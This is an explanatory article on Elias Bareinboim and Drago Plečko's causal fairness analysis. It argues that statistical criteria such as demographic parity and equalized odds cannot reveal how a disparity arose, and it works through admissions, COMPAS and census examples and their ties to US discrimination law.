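# Elias Bareinboim's argument that statistical fairness criteria are insufficient without causal structure

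## What does Bareinboim claim, and where has he said it?

Algorithmic fairness is a branch of computer science that studies whether automated decisions about loans, jobs, bail or university places treat groups of people justly. Researchers often judge this with a statistical criterion, a formula that compares a system's results for one group with its results for another. Elias Bareinboim, who directs the Causal Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at Columbia University, argues that such criteria are insufficient. They measure the size of a gap between groups, but whether the gap is discriminatory depends on how it arose, and he argues that an analyst needs a causal model to find that out.

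Suppose North College and South College each admit men at a rate 14 percentage points above the rate for women. At North, admissions officers mark women down. At South, officers ignore gender, but women apply more often to departments that reject most applicants. A table of admissions by gender can look the same for both colleges. North discriminates directly, while the gap at South may come only from a factor the college can lawfully consider, the applicant's choice of department.

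The 14 points come from a standard example, admissions to the University of California, Berkeley, which Peter Bickel and colleagues analysed in 1975. Plečko and Bareinboim (2022) use it to introduce their argument in *Causal Fairness Analysis*. They write that an admissions office would be breaking the rules if it looked at gender, but that its use of department choice "might be deemed acceptable". They chose "might" deliberately, and a footnote in their February 2023 revision adds that society may be to blame for steering women away from some departments even if the university is not.

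### Three statistical criteria

In the formulas below, X is the protected attribute, such as race or gender, and x0 and x1 are its two values. Y is the actual outcome, such as whether a borrower repays. Ŷ is the system's prediction, where 1 is the favourable one.

Demographic parity, also called statistical parity, requires equal rates of favourable predictions:

P(Ŷ = 1 | x1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | x0)

A bank meets demographic parity by approving the same share of applicants from each group. Bareinboim and his co-authors call the difference in average outcome between two groups, P(y | x1) − P(y | x0), the total variation (TV), so demographic parity means a TV of zero. Statisticians use "total variation" for a different quantity, a distance between distributions.

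Equalized odds requires equal error rates:

P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, x1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | Y = y, x0), for y = 0 and y = 1

This criterion requires that the share of good borrowers the bank wrongly refuses be the same in each group, and likewise the share of bad borrowers it wrongly approves. *Algorithmic Fairness in Business Analytics* (2022) says the criterion suits decisions that grant a benefit and in which mistakes are a burden.

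Predictive parity reverses the comparison. It starts from people who received the same prediction and requires that their actual outcomes match across groups:

P(Y = 1 | ŷ, x1) = P(Y = 1 | ŷ, x0)

If the bank meets it, approved borrowers default at the same rate whichever group they belong to.

All three formulas contain only group membership, prediction and outcome. They don't include the applicant's department, degree or age, or any information about what influenced what.

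### The causal alternative, with a hiring example

Bareinboim works with structural causal models, which he takes from Judea Pearl, his doctoral supervisor. A structural causal model consists of a set of observed variables, a set of unobserved background factors, an equation for each observed variable that computes it from its causes and background factors, and a probability distribution over the background factors. Each setting of the background factors corresponds to one person, and the equations use it to determine the values of that person's observed variables.

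An analyst can also use the equations to answer "what if" questions by replacing the equation for X with a chosen value and recomputing Y with the background factors unchanged. The result is the outcome the same person would have had with a different value of the protected attribute.

The conference tutorial *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Bareinboim and Plečko, 2022), which has the same title as their report, illustrates this with a start-up that is hiring. X is gender (1 for men), Z is age (1 for applicants over 40), W is whether the applicant has a PhD, and Y is the job offer. U is a background factor with a standard normal distribution. Bernoulli(p) is a draw that equals 1 with probability p, and expit is a function that turns any number into a probability.

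- X ← Bernoulli(expit(U))
- Z ← Bernoulli(expit(U))
- W ← Bernoulli(0.3)
- Y ← Bernoulli((X + Z − 2XZ)/5 + W/6)

Gender and age share the factor U, so the men in this pool tend to be older than the women. A PhD adds about 17 points to anyone's chance of an offer. The expression X + Z − 2XZ equals 1 for younger men and older women, and 0 for everyone else. A man under 40 therefore has a 20-point advantage over a woman under 40 with the same qualifications, while among people over 40, the woman has the advantage.

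The four variables correspond to the four parts of what Bareinboim and Plečko call the Standard Fairness Model, a template causal diagram with a protected attribute X, confounders Z, mediators W and an outcome Y. Confounders are characteristics, such as age, that are associated with the protected attribute but not caused by it. Mediators are characteristics, such as education, that the attribute may influence and that in turn influence the outcome. An analyst has to sort variables into these groups but need not specify how variables within a group affect one another, so the template requires fewer assumptions than a full diagram. In the tutorial, Berkeley admissions, the COMPAS tool for predicting reoffending and salaries in US census data all fit the template. *Causally Fair Generation with Large Language Models* (2026) later adopts it for language models.

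A disparity can travel along three kinds of path in this diagram.

The direct effect runs straight from X to Y. In the hiring case, it is how much a woman's chance of an offer would change if the start-up thought she was a man but her age and degree stayed the same.

The indirect effect runs through the mediators. If men held PhDs more often because of their gender, and the start-up rewarded PhDs, men would gain even if the employer never looked at gender. In the equations above, 30% of each group has a PhD, so gender has no effect through this path.

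The spurious effect runs through the confounders. The men in the pool happen to be older, and the start-up takes age into account, but gender does not cause the age difference.

The start-up's equations give men and women the same overall chance of an offer, so it satisfies demographic parity even though its rule depends on gender for every applicant. If the start-up treated its female applicants as men, their chance of an offer would rise by 3.6 points on average, since most of them are under 40. The male applicants tend to be older, which lowers their chance by about as much, so the two differences cancel. A causal measure can also miss the problem if it averages too broadly. Over all applicants, the direct effect of gender is zero because younger applicants would gain from being male and older ones would lose as much. Bareinboim and Plečko built the example to warn about this limitation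 in one of their own measures.

They separate the paths because people judge them differently. In their census example, a jury might accept salary differences that come from education but reject those that come from gender or age. TV combines all these differences into one number.

### The papers and lectures, 2018 to 2025

The argument goes back to *Fairness in Decision-Making* (2018), by Junzhe Zhang and Bareinboim, his doctoral adviser at Purdue University. The paper defines counterfactual versions of the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and derives a "causal explanation formula" that accounts for the whole observed disparity in terms of the three. Their other 2018 fairness paper, for NeurIPS, examines equalized odds and divides gaps in error rates in a similar way.

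Bareinboim's work with Drago Plečko, a statistician then at ETH Zürich, began to appear in 2021, when Bareinboim, Plečko and a third researcher gave a tutorial at FAccT, the main conference on algorithmic fairness. A technical report followed in July 2022 and developed a set of measures into a general framework. In it, Plečko and Bareinboim define the "Fundamental Problem of Causal Fairness Analysis" as the task of tracing a disparity in data back to the mechanisms behind it, and they set out the properties a measure needs for that task. They also provide a "Fairness Map", which relates existing measures to one another, and a "Fairness Cookbook", a step-by-step test for the two main legal doctrines of discrimination. A tutorial at ICML, a large machine-learning conference, covered the same material that month.

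The February 2023 revision arranged those doctrines along a spectrum. Disparate treatment, which forbids treating a person differently because of a protected attribute, is at the minimal end. Disparate impact, which concerns neutral-looking practices that harm a protected group, is at the other. Business necessity, the justification for using a job-relevant factor despite the disparity it produces, determines where a case falls between them. The revision's chapter on business necessity was little more than a placeholder, with all five sections starting on one page. When the work came out as a monograph, *Causal Fairness Analysis* (Plečko and Bareinboim, 2024), that chapter ran to more than fifty pages.

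Bareinboim has also taught the argument at Columbia, in a graduate course called Causal Inference II. His lecture slides with Plečko are undated, but they are probably no older than the 2023 revision, because their references to figures and definitions match its numbering. The slides outline five lectures over three days, the last on diagrams more detailed than the standard template. Bareinboim and Plečko also explain the legal terms, using a high-tech company's PhD requirement as the example of business necessity.

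The later joint papers take up narrower problems:

- Plečko and Bareinboim (2023), in *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, addressed a known conflict between those two criteria and argued that business necessity links them.
- Two papers at NeurIPS 2023 dealt with the spurious effect in finer detail and with decisions meant to control an outcome.
- A NeurIPS 2024 paper concerned the amplification of bias when predictions become decisions, and one at the AAAI conference in 2025 the trade-off between fairness and accuracy.
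- Plečko, Secombe, Clarke and colleagues (2025), in *An Algorithmic Approach for Causal Health Equity*, applied the Standard Fairness Model to racial differences in intensive-care outcomes. Bareinboim is the last of the ten authors.

All of these papers are joint work, and it is rarely possible to tell who wrote a given sentence. Plečko also has his own line of research, including *Fair data adaptation with quantile preservation*, a 2020 paper with Nicolai Meinshausen that presents a method for removing bias from training data. The ICML tutorial cites that paper, but its claims can't be attributed to Bareinboim.

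### From the report to the closing slide

In 2018 Zhang and Bareinboim wrote that the field did not yet understand the formal conditions a system must meet to be fair. Plečko and Bareinboim went further in their 2022 report, arguing that statistical measures alone cannot distinguish between the mechanisms that generate a disparity, "even if an unlimited amount of data is available". The 2024 monograph repeats the sentence unchanged. The claim concerns only what can be learned from statistical measures, and Plečko and Bareinboim acknowledge that good causal models are "not always trivial" to obtain.

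Much of the ICML tutorial is just as careful. One slide presents the Berkeley gap with the question of whether the university is guilty of gender discrimination. The answer given is "Don't know!" once the tutorial has introduced a rival explanation.

The closing slide goes further. Its first point is that a well-founded lawsuit claim of disparate treatment or disparate impact requires the plaintiff to causally connect the defendant's policy to the disparity. Below that is the line "No fairness claim can be made without solid causal underpinnings", attributed to "SCOTUS", the US Supreme Court. The slide doesn't put the line in quotation marks or name a case. The discussion of the legal doctrines addresses whether the Court held this.

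Taken literally, the line on the slide is a much broader claim than the sentence in the report. Suppose an auditor finds that a risk tool wrongly flags harmless Black defendants at twice the rate of harmless white ones. That is a claim about fairness in the sense of equalized odds, and it is true or false whatever the cause. The report's sentence implies only that the finding leaves the cause open, while the slide's line implies that the auditor cannot make the claim at all. It seems more reasonable to treat the report's sentence as Bareinboim's position and the slide as a slogan for it.

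Bareinboim may also not have spoken the line himself. The conference schedule for his tutorial with Plečko gives Bareinboim the first 65 minutes, on foundations, and Plečko the last 45, on practice. The closing slide falls in Plečko's part. Both men put their names to the slides, so the wording is still Bareinboim's as a co-author.

Recordings might show how Bareinboim makes the argument aloud. Class Central's *Causal Fairness Analysis* lists a video of the FAccT tutorial with a chapter on why causality matters, and the ICML tutorial was also filmed. Bareinboim also spoke alone in 2021, in a keynote at an ICML workshop and in *Causality and Fairness* (2021), a talk at a NeurIPS workshop. None of the listings includes a transcript.

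No interview or post from 2025 or 2026 turned up in which Bareinboim discusses fairness, only papers, slides and event listings. His curriculum vitae (2025) lists a talk at a University of Chicago event on normative considerations in measuring inequality, and a $100,000 grant to explain group differences in lending. In a Columbia Engineering magazine feature on his laboratory, the writer, not Bareinboim, credits causal reasoning with making AI fairer. The abstract of his most recent recorded lecture, *Towards Causal AI* (2026), given in September, lists five abilities an intelligent system should have. Fairness is not among them, but explanation is, and Bareinboim lists his fairness work under explanation on his home page.

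## Why can demographic parity and equalized odds not show how a disparity arose?

Demographic parity and equalized odds both compare rates between groups, and different mechanisms can produce the same difference in rates. Plečko and Bareinboim show this for demographic parity with a simplified model of the Berkeley admissions case.

### Two colleges with the same gap

In the model, X is gender (0 for women, 1 for men), D is the department (0 for arts and humanities, 1 for sciences) and Y is admission. Equal numbers of men and women apply. An applicant's chances of choosing science and of getting in are:

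- P(D = 1 | x) = 0.5 + λx
- P(Y = 1 | x, d) = 0.1 + αx + βd

Here λ is how much more often men choose science, α is the bonus that admissions officers give to men, and β is the advantage of applying to a science department. Half of the women apply to science, so their admission rate is 0.1 + 0.5β. The rate for men is 0.1 + α + (0.5 + λ)β. Subtracting one from the other gives the total variation:

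TV = α + λβ

Gender contributes α directly and λβ through the choice of department. Suppose λ is 0.2. At South College, where officers ignore gender, α is 0 and β is 0.7, so the gap is 0.2 × 0.7, or 14 percentage points. At North College, where officers favour men and ignore the department, α is 0.14 and β is 0. The gap is again 14 points. An auditor who knows only the TV cannot tell which college is which. (The slides for Plečko and Bareinboim's ICML tutorial print 0.3 in place of both 0.7 and 0.14, which would give gaps of 6 and 30 points.)

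An auditor with the full records could easily tell South from North. South admits 80% of science applicants and 10% of arts applicants, whatever their gender. North admits 24% of men and 10% of women in both departments. The rival model reproduces only the total variation (TV), the overall gap in admission rates between men and women, although the tutorial slides describe it as able to generate the same data. The example therefore shows that demographic parity discards useful information, but not that statistics in general fail, because comparing admission rates within departments recovers that information.

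### Identical data, different causes

A stronger claim is that even complete data can leave the cause of a disparity undetermined. The following example is original, though its setting resembles a dispute over religion and hiring in Zhang and Bareinboim's *Fairness in Decision-Making*. A company ignores religion and hires 80% of applicants with a degree and 10% of those without one. Secular applicants are more likely to have a degree.

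| Applicants | Number | Hired |
|---|---|---|
| Secular, with a degree | 350 | 280 |
| Secular, without a degree | 150 | 15 |
| Religious, with a degree | 250 | 200 |
| Religious, without a degree | 250 | 25 |

The company hires 59% of secular applicants and 45% of religious ones, the same rates as for men and women at South College. At least two causal histories fit this table.

Perhaps religion affects education (X → W → Y, where X is 1 for secular applicants and W is 1 for those with a degree). Half of the applicants grow up secular, and 70% of them get a degree, compared with 50% of religious applicants. The 14-point gap is then an indirect effect, because a religious upbringing keeps some people from getting a degree and therefore a job.

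Or perhaps education affects religion (X ← W → Y). In this version 60% of people get a degree, and afterwards 7/12 of the graduates and 3/8 of the others are secular:

- P(W = 1) = 0.6
- P(X = 1 | W = 1) = 7/12 and P(X = 1 | W = 0) = 3/8
- Y ← Bernoulli(0.1 + 0.7W)

Now the gap is spurious. If a religious applicant had been secular instead, the chance of a job would have been the same.

Both histories give every combination of religion, degree and hiring the same probability, so any statistic an auditor computes from these three columns will be the same under both, including the error rates of a prediction based on religion and education. A larger sample would not help tell the histories apart. Knowing whether people usually lose their faith before or after university might, but that information is not in the table. The causal direction is easier to settle for gender and department because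 it relies on the uncontroversial causal assumption that applying to a department does not change an applicant's gender.

Plečko and Bareinboim have their own pair of models with identical data, and in their case even the causal diagrams agree. A start-up pays men more than equally good women, but women perform better by enough to cancel the difference:

- Performance: W ← −X + U_W
- Salary: Y ← X + W + U_Y

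In this version, changing an employee's gender would not change that employee's salary. The alternative version reverses the sign of the background factor U_W for men. Because U_W is symmetric around zero, the data look the same, but changing gender would now alter almost everyone's salary, raising some and lowering others. The average effect is zero in both versions, so the data and the diagram do not determine the effect on individuals here.

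The general result behind such examples is the causal hierarchy theorem, which Bareinboim and three colleagues published in 2022. Under this theorem, observational data alone almost never determine a system's counterfactual probabilities. "Almost never" is a technical term here, meaning that exceptions exist but make up a vanishing share of the possible models. To answer "what if" questions, an analyst therefore has to add assumptions, such as a causal diagram.

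### What the Berkeley data can rule out

Data can still refute some causal hypotheses. *Revisiting the Berkeley Admissions data* (Bhadane, Mooij and colleagues, 2025) identifies which ones for Bareinboim's example, graduate admissions at Berkeley in 1973. Berkeley had 12,763 applicants that year and admitted about 44.2% of the men and 34.6% of the women, a gap of just under 10 percentage points. The 14-point gap in Bareinboim's papers probably comes from a widely used extract that covers only the six largest departments.

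If nothing unobserved affects both an applicant's choice of department and the admission decision, the analyst can compare men's and women's admission rates within each department, as Bickel and colleagues did. A clear difference would refute the hypothesis that sex has no direct effect on the decision. Equal rates would not prove that hypothesis, because a direct effect can exist without making the rates differ.

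The statistician William Kruskal objected to Bickel that there might well be such an unobserved factor, for example the applicant's state of residence. Skill in a particular subject is another candidate. Within a department, the men and women may then differ in ways that matter for admission, and comparing their rates can mislead in either direction. Bhadane and colleagues show that one test remains. If sex has no direct effect, then for every department d:

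max P(d, admitted | sex) + max P(d, rejected | sex) ≤ 1

Each maximum is the larger of the figures for men and for women. If everyone applied to a single department that admitted 24% of men and 10% of women, the sum would be 0.24 + 0.90 = 1.14, and the analyst could reject the hypothesis. But the test is weak, because North College passes it with sums of 0.70 for science and 0.52 for arts, although its officers favour men in both departments. A hidden factor could in principle have produced North's figures without any favouritism.

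The real data also satisfy the inequality. Bhadane and colleagues drew a million samples of the admission probabilities consistent with the records of the six departments, and none violated it. They conclude that fairness at Berkeley is "undecidable" from these data. This supports Bareinboim's general claim, but it also affects his favourite example, because the verdict of no direct discrimination at Berkeley depends on there being no hidden factor. Most papers that cite the case assume this without discussion.

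### Splitting the gap into three parts

Plečko and Bareinboim say that total variation (TV) lacks admissibility. A measure is admissible for a pathway if it equals zero in every model where that pathway is absent. An analyst who finds a non-zero value can then conclude that the pathway exists.

Their first lemma is that TV is not admissible for the direct, indirect or spurious pathway, meaning that TV can be nonzero when that pathway is absent. The two colleges prove this. Both have a TV of 14 points, although South has no direct effect, North has no indirect effect, and neither has confounders that could create a spurious effect.

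A TV of zero is no more informative, as the start-up's hiring rule showed. In one of Zhang and Bareinboim's simulations, TV was only 0.009, while the direct effect was −0.81 and the indirect effect −0.80. These two cancel, because the formula that connects them to TV subtracts one from the other. This is their causal explanation formula:

TV = DE(x0→x1) − IE(x1→x0) − SE(x1→x0)

DE, IE and SE are the direct, indirect and spurious effects, and the arrows show the direction of the change. The formula is easiest to follow as three steps from the women's admission rate to the men's.

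1. Start with the actual women, and have the officers treat them as men while their choice of department stays the same. The change in their admission rate is the direct effect.
2. Give them the departments they would have chosen as men. This change comes from the indirect pathway.
3. Replace them with the actual men. Any remaining change is spurious, since it comes from differences between the groups that gender did not cause.

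Each step starts where the previous one ended, so the steps must add up to the whole gap. The table applies them to the two colleges and to the version of the hiring example where education affects religion. In the hiring example, the steps go from religious to secular applicants.

| | Actual rate, x0 | After step 1 | After step 2 | Actual rate, x1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South College | 45% | 45% | 59% | 59% |
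| North College | 10% | 24% | 24% | 24% |
| Hiring, education affects religion | 45% | 45% | 45% | 59% |

The formula subtracts the indirect and spurious effects because Zhang and Bareinboim measure them in reverse, from x1 to x0. At South College, switching from the men's departments to the women's lowers the admission rate by 14 percentage points, so the indirect effect is −0.14 and the formula gives 0 − (−0.14) − 0 = 0.14.

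In linear models, reversing the direction only changes the sign, so Zhang and Bareinboim can write TV as a sum of the three effects. In other models, it can also change the size. For instance, if officers gave men extra credit for choosing science, the effect of department would depend on whether they thought the applicant was a man or a woman. The split then depends on the order of the steps. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore average the direct and indirect effects over both orders, a convention that the data do not determine.

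Unlike TV, each of the three effects is admissible for its own pathway. Under the assumptions of the Standard Fairness Model, an analyst can also estimate all three from ordinary data. For the colleges, the direct effect is the gap between men and women within each department, averaged over the departments that women apply to:

DE = Σ [P(y | x1, d) − P(y | x0, d)] × P(d | x0), summed over departments d

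This is close to what Bickel did without causal notation. The causal model gives a reason to interpret the average as the effect of gender, but that reason would not hold if Kruskal's hidden factor were present.

### The same problem with error rates

Equalized odds also uses people's actual outcomes, but Zhang and Bareinboim, in *Equality of Opportunity in Classification* (2018), show that it has the same weakness. They imagine three tools for predicting reoffending, one that uses only race, one that uses only prior convictions, and one that uses only a demographic trait such as age group. In their deliberately extreme population, the three characteristics coincide perfectly. Among defendants who would not reoffend, each tool therefore flags every Black defendant and no white defendant, a gap in false positive rates of 100 percentage points. The gap is direct for the tool that uses race,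 indirect for the one that uses convictions, and spurious for the one that uses age.

Zhang and Bareinboim acknowledge that others identified this weakness before them. Moritz Hardt and colleagues, who proposed equalized odds in 2016, called their own criterion oblivious because it depends only on the prediction, the outcome and the protected attribute. In 2017, Niki Kilbertus and colleagues likewise argued that criteria based on observed data alone cannot settle questions of discrimination, and that researchers should state their causal assumptions. Zhang and Bareinboim added a way to divide the disparity into parts.

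Their formula has the same form as the one for TV. Write ER for the difference in error rates between the groups among people with the same actual outcome. Then:

ER = ERd(x0→x1) − ERi(x1→x0) − ERs(x1→x0)

The comparison now starts with white defendants who did not reoffend. The analyst asks how often the tool would flag them if it treated them as Black. The analyst then asks how often it would flag them if they also had the prior convictions they would have had as Black defendants who did not reoffend. Finally, the analyst compares this second rate with the rate for actual Black defendants who did not reoffend.

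These parts are harder to estimate than those of TV, because selecting people by their outcome creates new associations. Suppose youth and prior convictions both raise the risk of reoffending but are unrelated in the whole population. Among people who did not reoffend, the young will then tend to have fewer convictions than the old. In Zhang and Bareinboim's diagram of the COMPAS data, their method cannot estimate the parts for a tool that uses race, demographic traits and prior convictions, but it can if the tool does not use convictions.

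They also tested what happens when a developer narrows the error-rate gap without looking at its parts. On synthetic data, they trained one classifier with no fairness constraint, a second that had to halve the gap in false positive rates, and a third that had to halve each of the gap's three parts.

| Classifier | Accuracy | Gap in false positive rates | Direct part |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 90.4% | −0.476 | 0.381 |
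| Gap halved | 90.4% | −0.238 | 0.620 |
| Each part halved | 90.1% | −0.238 | 0.191 |

Halving the overall gap did not reduce accuracy and looked like an improvement, but the direct part of the gap grew by more than half. The direct part had the opposite sign to the overall gap, so strengthening it was one way to bring the total closer to zero. Halving each part produced the same overall gap with much less direct discrimination, but lowered accuracy by 0.3 points.

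This shows that the side effect can happen, not that it usually does. In Zhang and Bareinboim's experiment on the real COMPAS data, without prior convictions, the direct part was 0.015 for the classifier with an error-rate constraint and −0.066 for the unconstrained one. The constraint reduced direct discrimination in that case but did not remove it.

### Why forcing TV to zero leaves the parts in place

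A developer might accept that TV cannot explain a gap and still hope that removing the gap removes whatever caused it. Plečko and Bareinboim's Fair Prediction Theorem is an argument against that hope. It applies under these conditions:

- The data come from a linear model that fits the Standard Fairness Model, with a protected attribute that takes two values.
- Nature draws every coefficient in the model at random, uniformly between −1 and 1.
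- The developer picks the linear predictor with the smallest mean squared error among those with a TV of zero.

The probability that this predictor's direct, indirect and spurious effects are all exactly zero is then zero. For any number of confounders and mediators, there is also some margin ε such that all three effects fall within ε of zero with probability at most 1/4.

Plečko and Bareinboim explain the reason geometrically in their slides. A linear predictor is a set of weights, one for each variable. Requiring TV to be zero imposes one equation on those weights, and with three variables the solutions form a plane. Requiring each effect to be zero imposes three equations, whose only common solution is the point where every weight is zero. The most accurate predictor on the plane need not lie at that point and will normally have nonzero effects that cancel.

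The geometry also shows that the standard is demanding, since with one confounder and one mediator, the only linear predictor that meets it ignores all information about the applicant. Few developers would want such a predictor, and the law may allow some of the pathways anyway. The theorem behind the 1/4 bound guarantees that a margin exists but not how large it is, so the remaining effects in a given case could be too small to matter. Real coefficients are also not random draws, so 1/4 is not an estimate of how often actual systems pass.

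Plečko and Bareinboim tested three standard methods for achieving demographic parity on COMPAS data from Broward County, Florida, where the tool was 9 percentage points more likely to classify non-white defendants as high-risk. One method reweights the training data, another adds a constraint during training, and the last adjusts the predictions afterwards. Compared with a random forest trained without these methods, all three reduced TV substantially, but none eliminated the direct, indirect and spurious effects. The theorem concerns linear regressions and these methods produce classifiers, so the experiment suggests that the problem extends beyond the cases the theorem covers.

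## How does the argument connect to disparate treatment and disparate impact?

US discrimination law permits some sources of a disparity and prohibits others, and Bareinboim argues that causal pathways express this distinction. Under Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964, the main federal law on job discrimination, an employee can allege disparate treatment or disparate impact.

Plečko and Bareinboim take their test for disparate treatment from the legal scholars Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst. The test is whether a similar person outside the protected group "would not have suffered the same fate", and they formalize it as the direct effect.

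A minimum height for warehouse staff is a typical disparate-impact case, because it doesn't mention gender but excludes more women than men. Plečko and Bareinboim assign such cases to the indirect and spurious effects, because the practice works through a characteristic other than gender. In the causal version, the business-necessity defence allows an effect through a pathway that would otherwise be forbidden.

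The mapping between these legal doctrines and causal pathways is not entirely consistent. Plečko and Bareinboim (2024) write in *Mind the Gap* that disparate impact may cover any pathway, including the direct one, if it produces a large disparity, but their testing procedure uses the narrower definition.

### Why total variation cannot express business necessity

In the admissions model, TV = α + λβ, where α is the bonus officers give to men and λβ is the part of the gap that runs through department choice. If a court accepts department choice as a lawful factor, it needs a rule that requires α to be zero but does not restrict λβ.

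A limit on TV cannot do this. If the court demands a TV of zero, South College, where λβ is 0.14, must either change its departments or set α to −0.14, which means its officers would mark men down by 14 percentage points. If the court instead tolerates a gap of 14 points, North College passes, even though its whole gap is direct discrimination.

### The Fairness Cookbook

Plečko and Bareinboim's alternative is the Fairness Cookbook. Their ICML tutorial sets it out in five steps:

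1. Gather data on past decisions.
2. Draw the causal diagram, or at least sort the variables into the groups of the Standard Fairness Model.
3. Choose the business-necessity set, which can contain the confounders Z, the mediators W, both or neither. It can never contain the direct effect.
4. Estimate the direct effect. If its 95% confidence interval excludes zero, report evidence of disparate treatment.
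5. Estimate the indirect effect unless the set contains W, and the spurious effect unless it contains Z. If either interval excludes zero, report evidence of disparate impact.

The intervals come from bootstrapping, which recomputes the estimate on many random resamples of the data. If the average direct effect is zero, the analyst can repeat the test within subgroups such as age bands, which would catch a start-up that favours younger men and older women. An employer with few records can pass because its intervals are wide, so a pass means only that the analyst found no evidence of discrimination.

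Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply to each college. Department choice is the only mediator, and there are no confounders.

| | Direct effect | Indirect effect | Verdict if department choice is excused | Verdict if it is not |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South College | 0 | 14 points | No evidence of discrimination | Evidence of disparate impact |
| North College | 14 points | 0 | Evidence of disparate treatment | Evidence of disparate treatment |

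South's verdict changes only because of step 3, which Plečko and Bareinboim leave to "societal consensus and legal requirements". Its records stay the same, and sampling error does not explain the change, since the interval for its indirect effect would run from about 11 to 17 points.

Title VII has a further stage that the Cookbook lacks. Even if an employer proves business necessity, the employee can win by identifying an equally effective practice with less disparate impact that the employer refuses to adopt. For example, a company that requires a PhD might do just as well with a skills test that excludes fewer women. Once the analyst has put W in the business-necessity set, the Cookbook has no step for comparing the PhD requirement with the skills test.

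### The census analysis

Plečko and Bareinboim applied the Cookbook to 2018 US census data on government employees, in which men earned about $14,000 a year more than women. The confounders were age, race and nationality. The mediators were family status, education and information about the job.

| Component | Estimate | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | $9,980 | ± $1,049 |
| Indirect | $5,126 | ± $778 |
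| Spurious | −$1,675 | ± $955 |

The analyst in the example treats pay differences due to the confounders as justified, but not those due to the mediators, and therefore reports evidence of both disparate treatment and disparate impact. The three components add up to $13,431, close to the observed gap. The report's formula subtracts the spurious effect, which would give $16,781, so the printed sign of that effect probably follows the opposite convention. If so, differences in age, race and nationality slightly narrowed the pay gap.

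An employer would be most likely to defend education and type of work as necessary, and the tutorial's imaginary jury accepted education but rejected age. The census analyst does the reverse, excusing age but not education. Under the Standard Fairness Model, an analyst must excuse all the mediators or none, so excusing education would have meant either excusing family status too or drawing a more detailed diagram.

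The survey also covers many employers, so the $9,980 does not show that any one of them discriminated. Part of it could reflect pay factors missing from the data, such as years of service.

### Statistical parity and predictive parity

In *Reconciling Predictive and Statistical Parity*, Plečko and Bareinboim use business necessity to relate statistical parity (another name for demographic parity) to predictive parity. The two conflict as blanket rules. If a predictor met both, the groups' overall outcome rates would have to match as well:

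P(y | x1) = Σ P(y | ŷ) P(ŷ) = P(y | x0), summed over predictions ŷ

No predictor can therefore satisfy both criteria when the groups' actual outcomes differ.

To find out what predictive parity means causally, Plečko and Bareinboim split its measure into two parts, for a diagram without confounders:

P(y | x1, ŷ) − P(y | x0, ŷ) = [P(y_x1 | x1, ŷ) − P(y_x0 | x1, ŷ)] + [P(y_x0 | ŷ_x1) − P(y_x0 | ŷ_x0)]

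Here y_x0 is the outcome a person would have had with attribute x0, and ŷ_x1 denotes people whose prediction would be ŷ if they had attribute x1. The first bracket measures how much the attribute changed the actual outcomes of people in group x1. The second compares the outcomes that two sets of people would have had with attribute x0, where one set would get prediction ŷ with attribute x1 and the other would get it with x0.

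Suppose being male adds $8,000 to a salary, partly directly and partly through qualifications, and a predictor captures this accurately. It predicts $60,000 for a certain man and a certain woman. Had he been a woman, the man would have earned $52,000, so the first bracket is $8,000. That $52,000 is $8,000 less than the woman's $60,000, so the second bracket is −$8,000. The sum is zero, and predictive parity holds because the prediction includes the full effect of gender.

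A pathway that business necessity does not excuse must therefore have zero effect on the prediction, while an excused pathway's effect on the prediction must equal its effect on the actual outcome. Excusing no pathways leads to statistical parity, excusing all of them leads to predictive parity, and other choices fall in between.

The impossibility result still holds, but a designer can now choose between the criteria for each causal pathway. Some choices are unlawful. Full predictive parity requires excusing the direct effect as well, and Title VII has stated since 1991 that business necessity is no defence to intentional discrimination. Plečko and Bareinboim also cite no legal authority for requiring excused effects to match those in past outcomes. If a company used to overpay for degrees, matching its old salaries would preserve the overpayment.

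They tested the rule on COMPAS, imagining a Florida court that excuses age and gender but not race or criminal record. The table gives each pathway's contribution, in percentage points, to the gap between non-white and white defendants. It reverses the paper's signs for the indirect and spurious effects so that each column adds up to the gap.

| Pathway | Actual reoffending | COMPAS predictions | Adjusted predictions |
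|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | −0.1 | 6.0 | −0.7 |
| Indirect | 5.1 | 7.7 | 0.3 |
| Spurious | 3.2 | 3.8 | 2.8 |

COMPAS fails on the direct effect, whose margin of error is about 3 points, and on the indirect effect. It passes on the spurious effect, which does not differ significantly from the one for actual reoffending. The adjusted predictions, which Plečko and Bareinboim produced by removing the direct and indirect effects, pass all three tests but are further from predictive parity. (The columns imply a gap of about 8 points in reoffending and 17.5 in predictions. The 9-point gap in their earlier report, described there as a gap in risk classifications, therefore probably refers to reoffending.)

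When they varied the excused set, the results changed as expected. Excusing nothing brought predictions closest to statistical parity, while excusing both confounders and mediators brought them closest to predictive parity and made them more accurate.

A real court would probably let a risk tool use prior convictions. In *Mind the Gap*, the imaginary court also allows this, and COMPAS still fails on the direct effect. Neither Title VII nor the Fair Housing Act covers COMPAS's predictions, so the imaginary court's verdicts only illustrate the method.

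*Mind the Gap* also shows how a company can widen a disparity when it turns scores into decisions. Suppose it used to hire 51% of men and 49% of women, and a model now gives every man a score of 51% and every woman a score of 49%. If the company hires everyone who scores at least 50%, it hires every man and no woman. Plečko and Bareinboim therefore distinguish weak business necessity, which would excuse only the original 2-point difference, from strong business necessity, which would also excuse the other 98 points. They leave this choice to regulators, since existing rules do not address it.

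### What the courts required

The ICML tutorial quotes the US Supreme Court to explain why causality matters for fair AI. The slide appears to swap the dates of the quotations. It dates the disparate-impact quotations 2008, but they come from *Texas Department of Housing and Community Affairs v. Inclusive Communities Project, Inc.* (2015). It dates the age-discrimination quotations 2015, but they come from *Gross v. FBL Financial Services*, which the Court decided in June 2009, during its 2008 term.

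*Gross* supports the link between disparate treatment and the direct effect. The Court held that an employee alleging age discrimination must prove age was the "but-for" cause, meaning the employer would otherwise have decided differently. In *Bostock v. Clayton County* (2020), the Court explained the but-for test as changing one thing at a time to see whether the outcome changes, much as an analyst does with a structural causal model.

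The direct effect still doesn't match disparate treatment exactly. Under Title VII, an employee can establish a violation by proving that race or gender was a motivating factor, even if the employer would have made the same decision anyway and the direct effect on that employee is therefore zero. Disparate treatment also depends on intent. A manager who rejects certain zip codes to keep out Black applicants commits disparate treatment, but the Standard Fairness Model would normally class zip code as a confounder and the effect as spurious.

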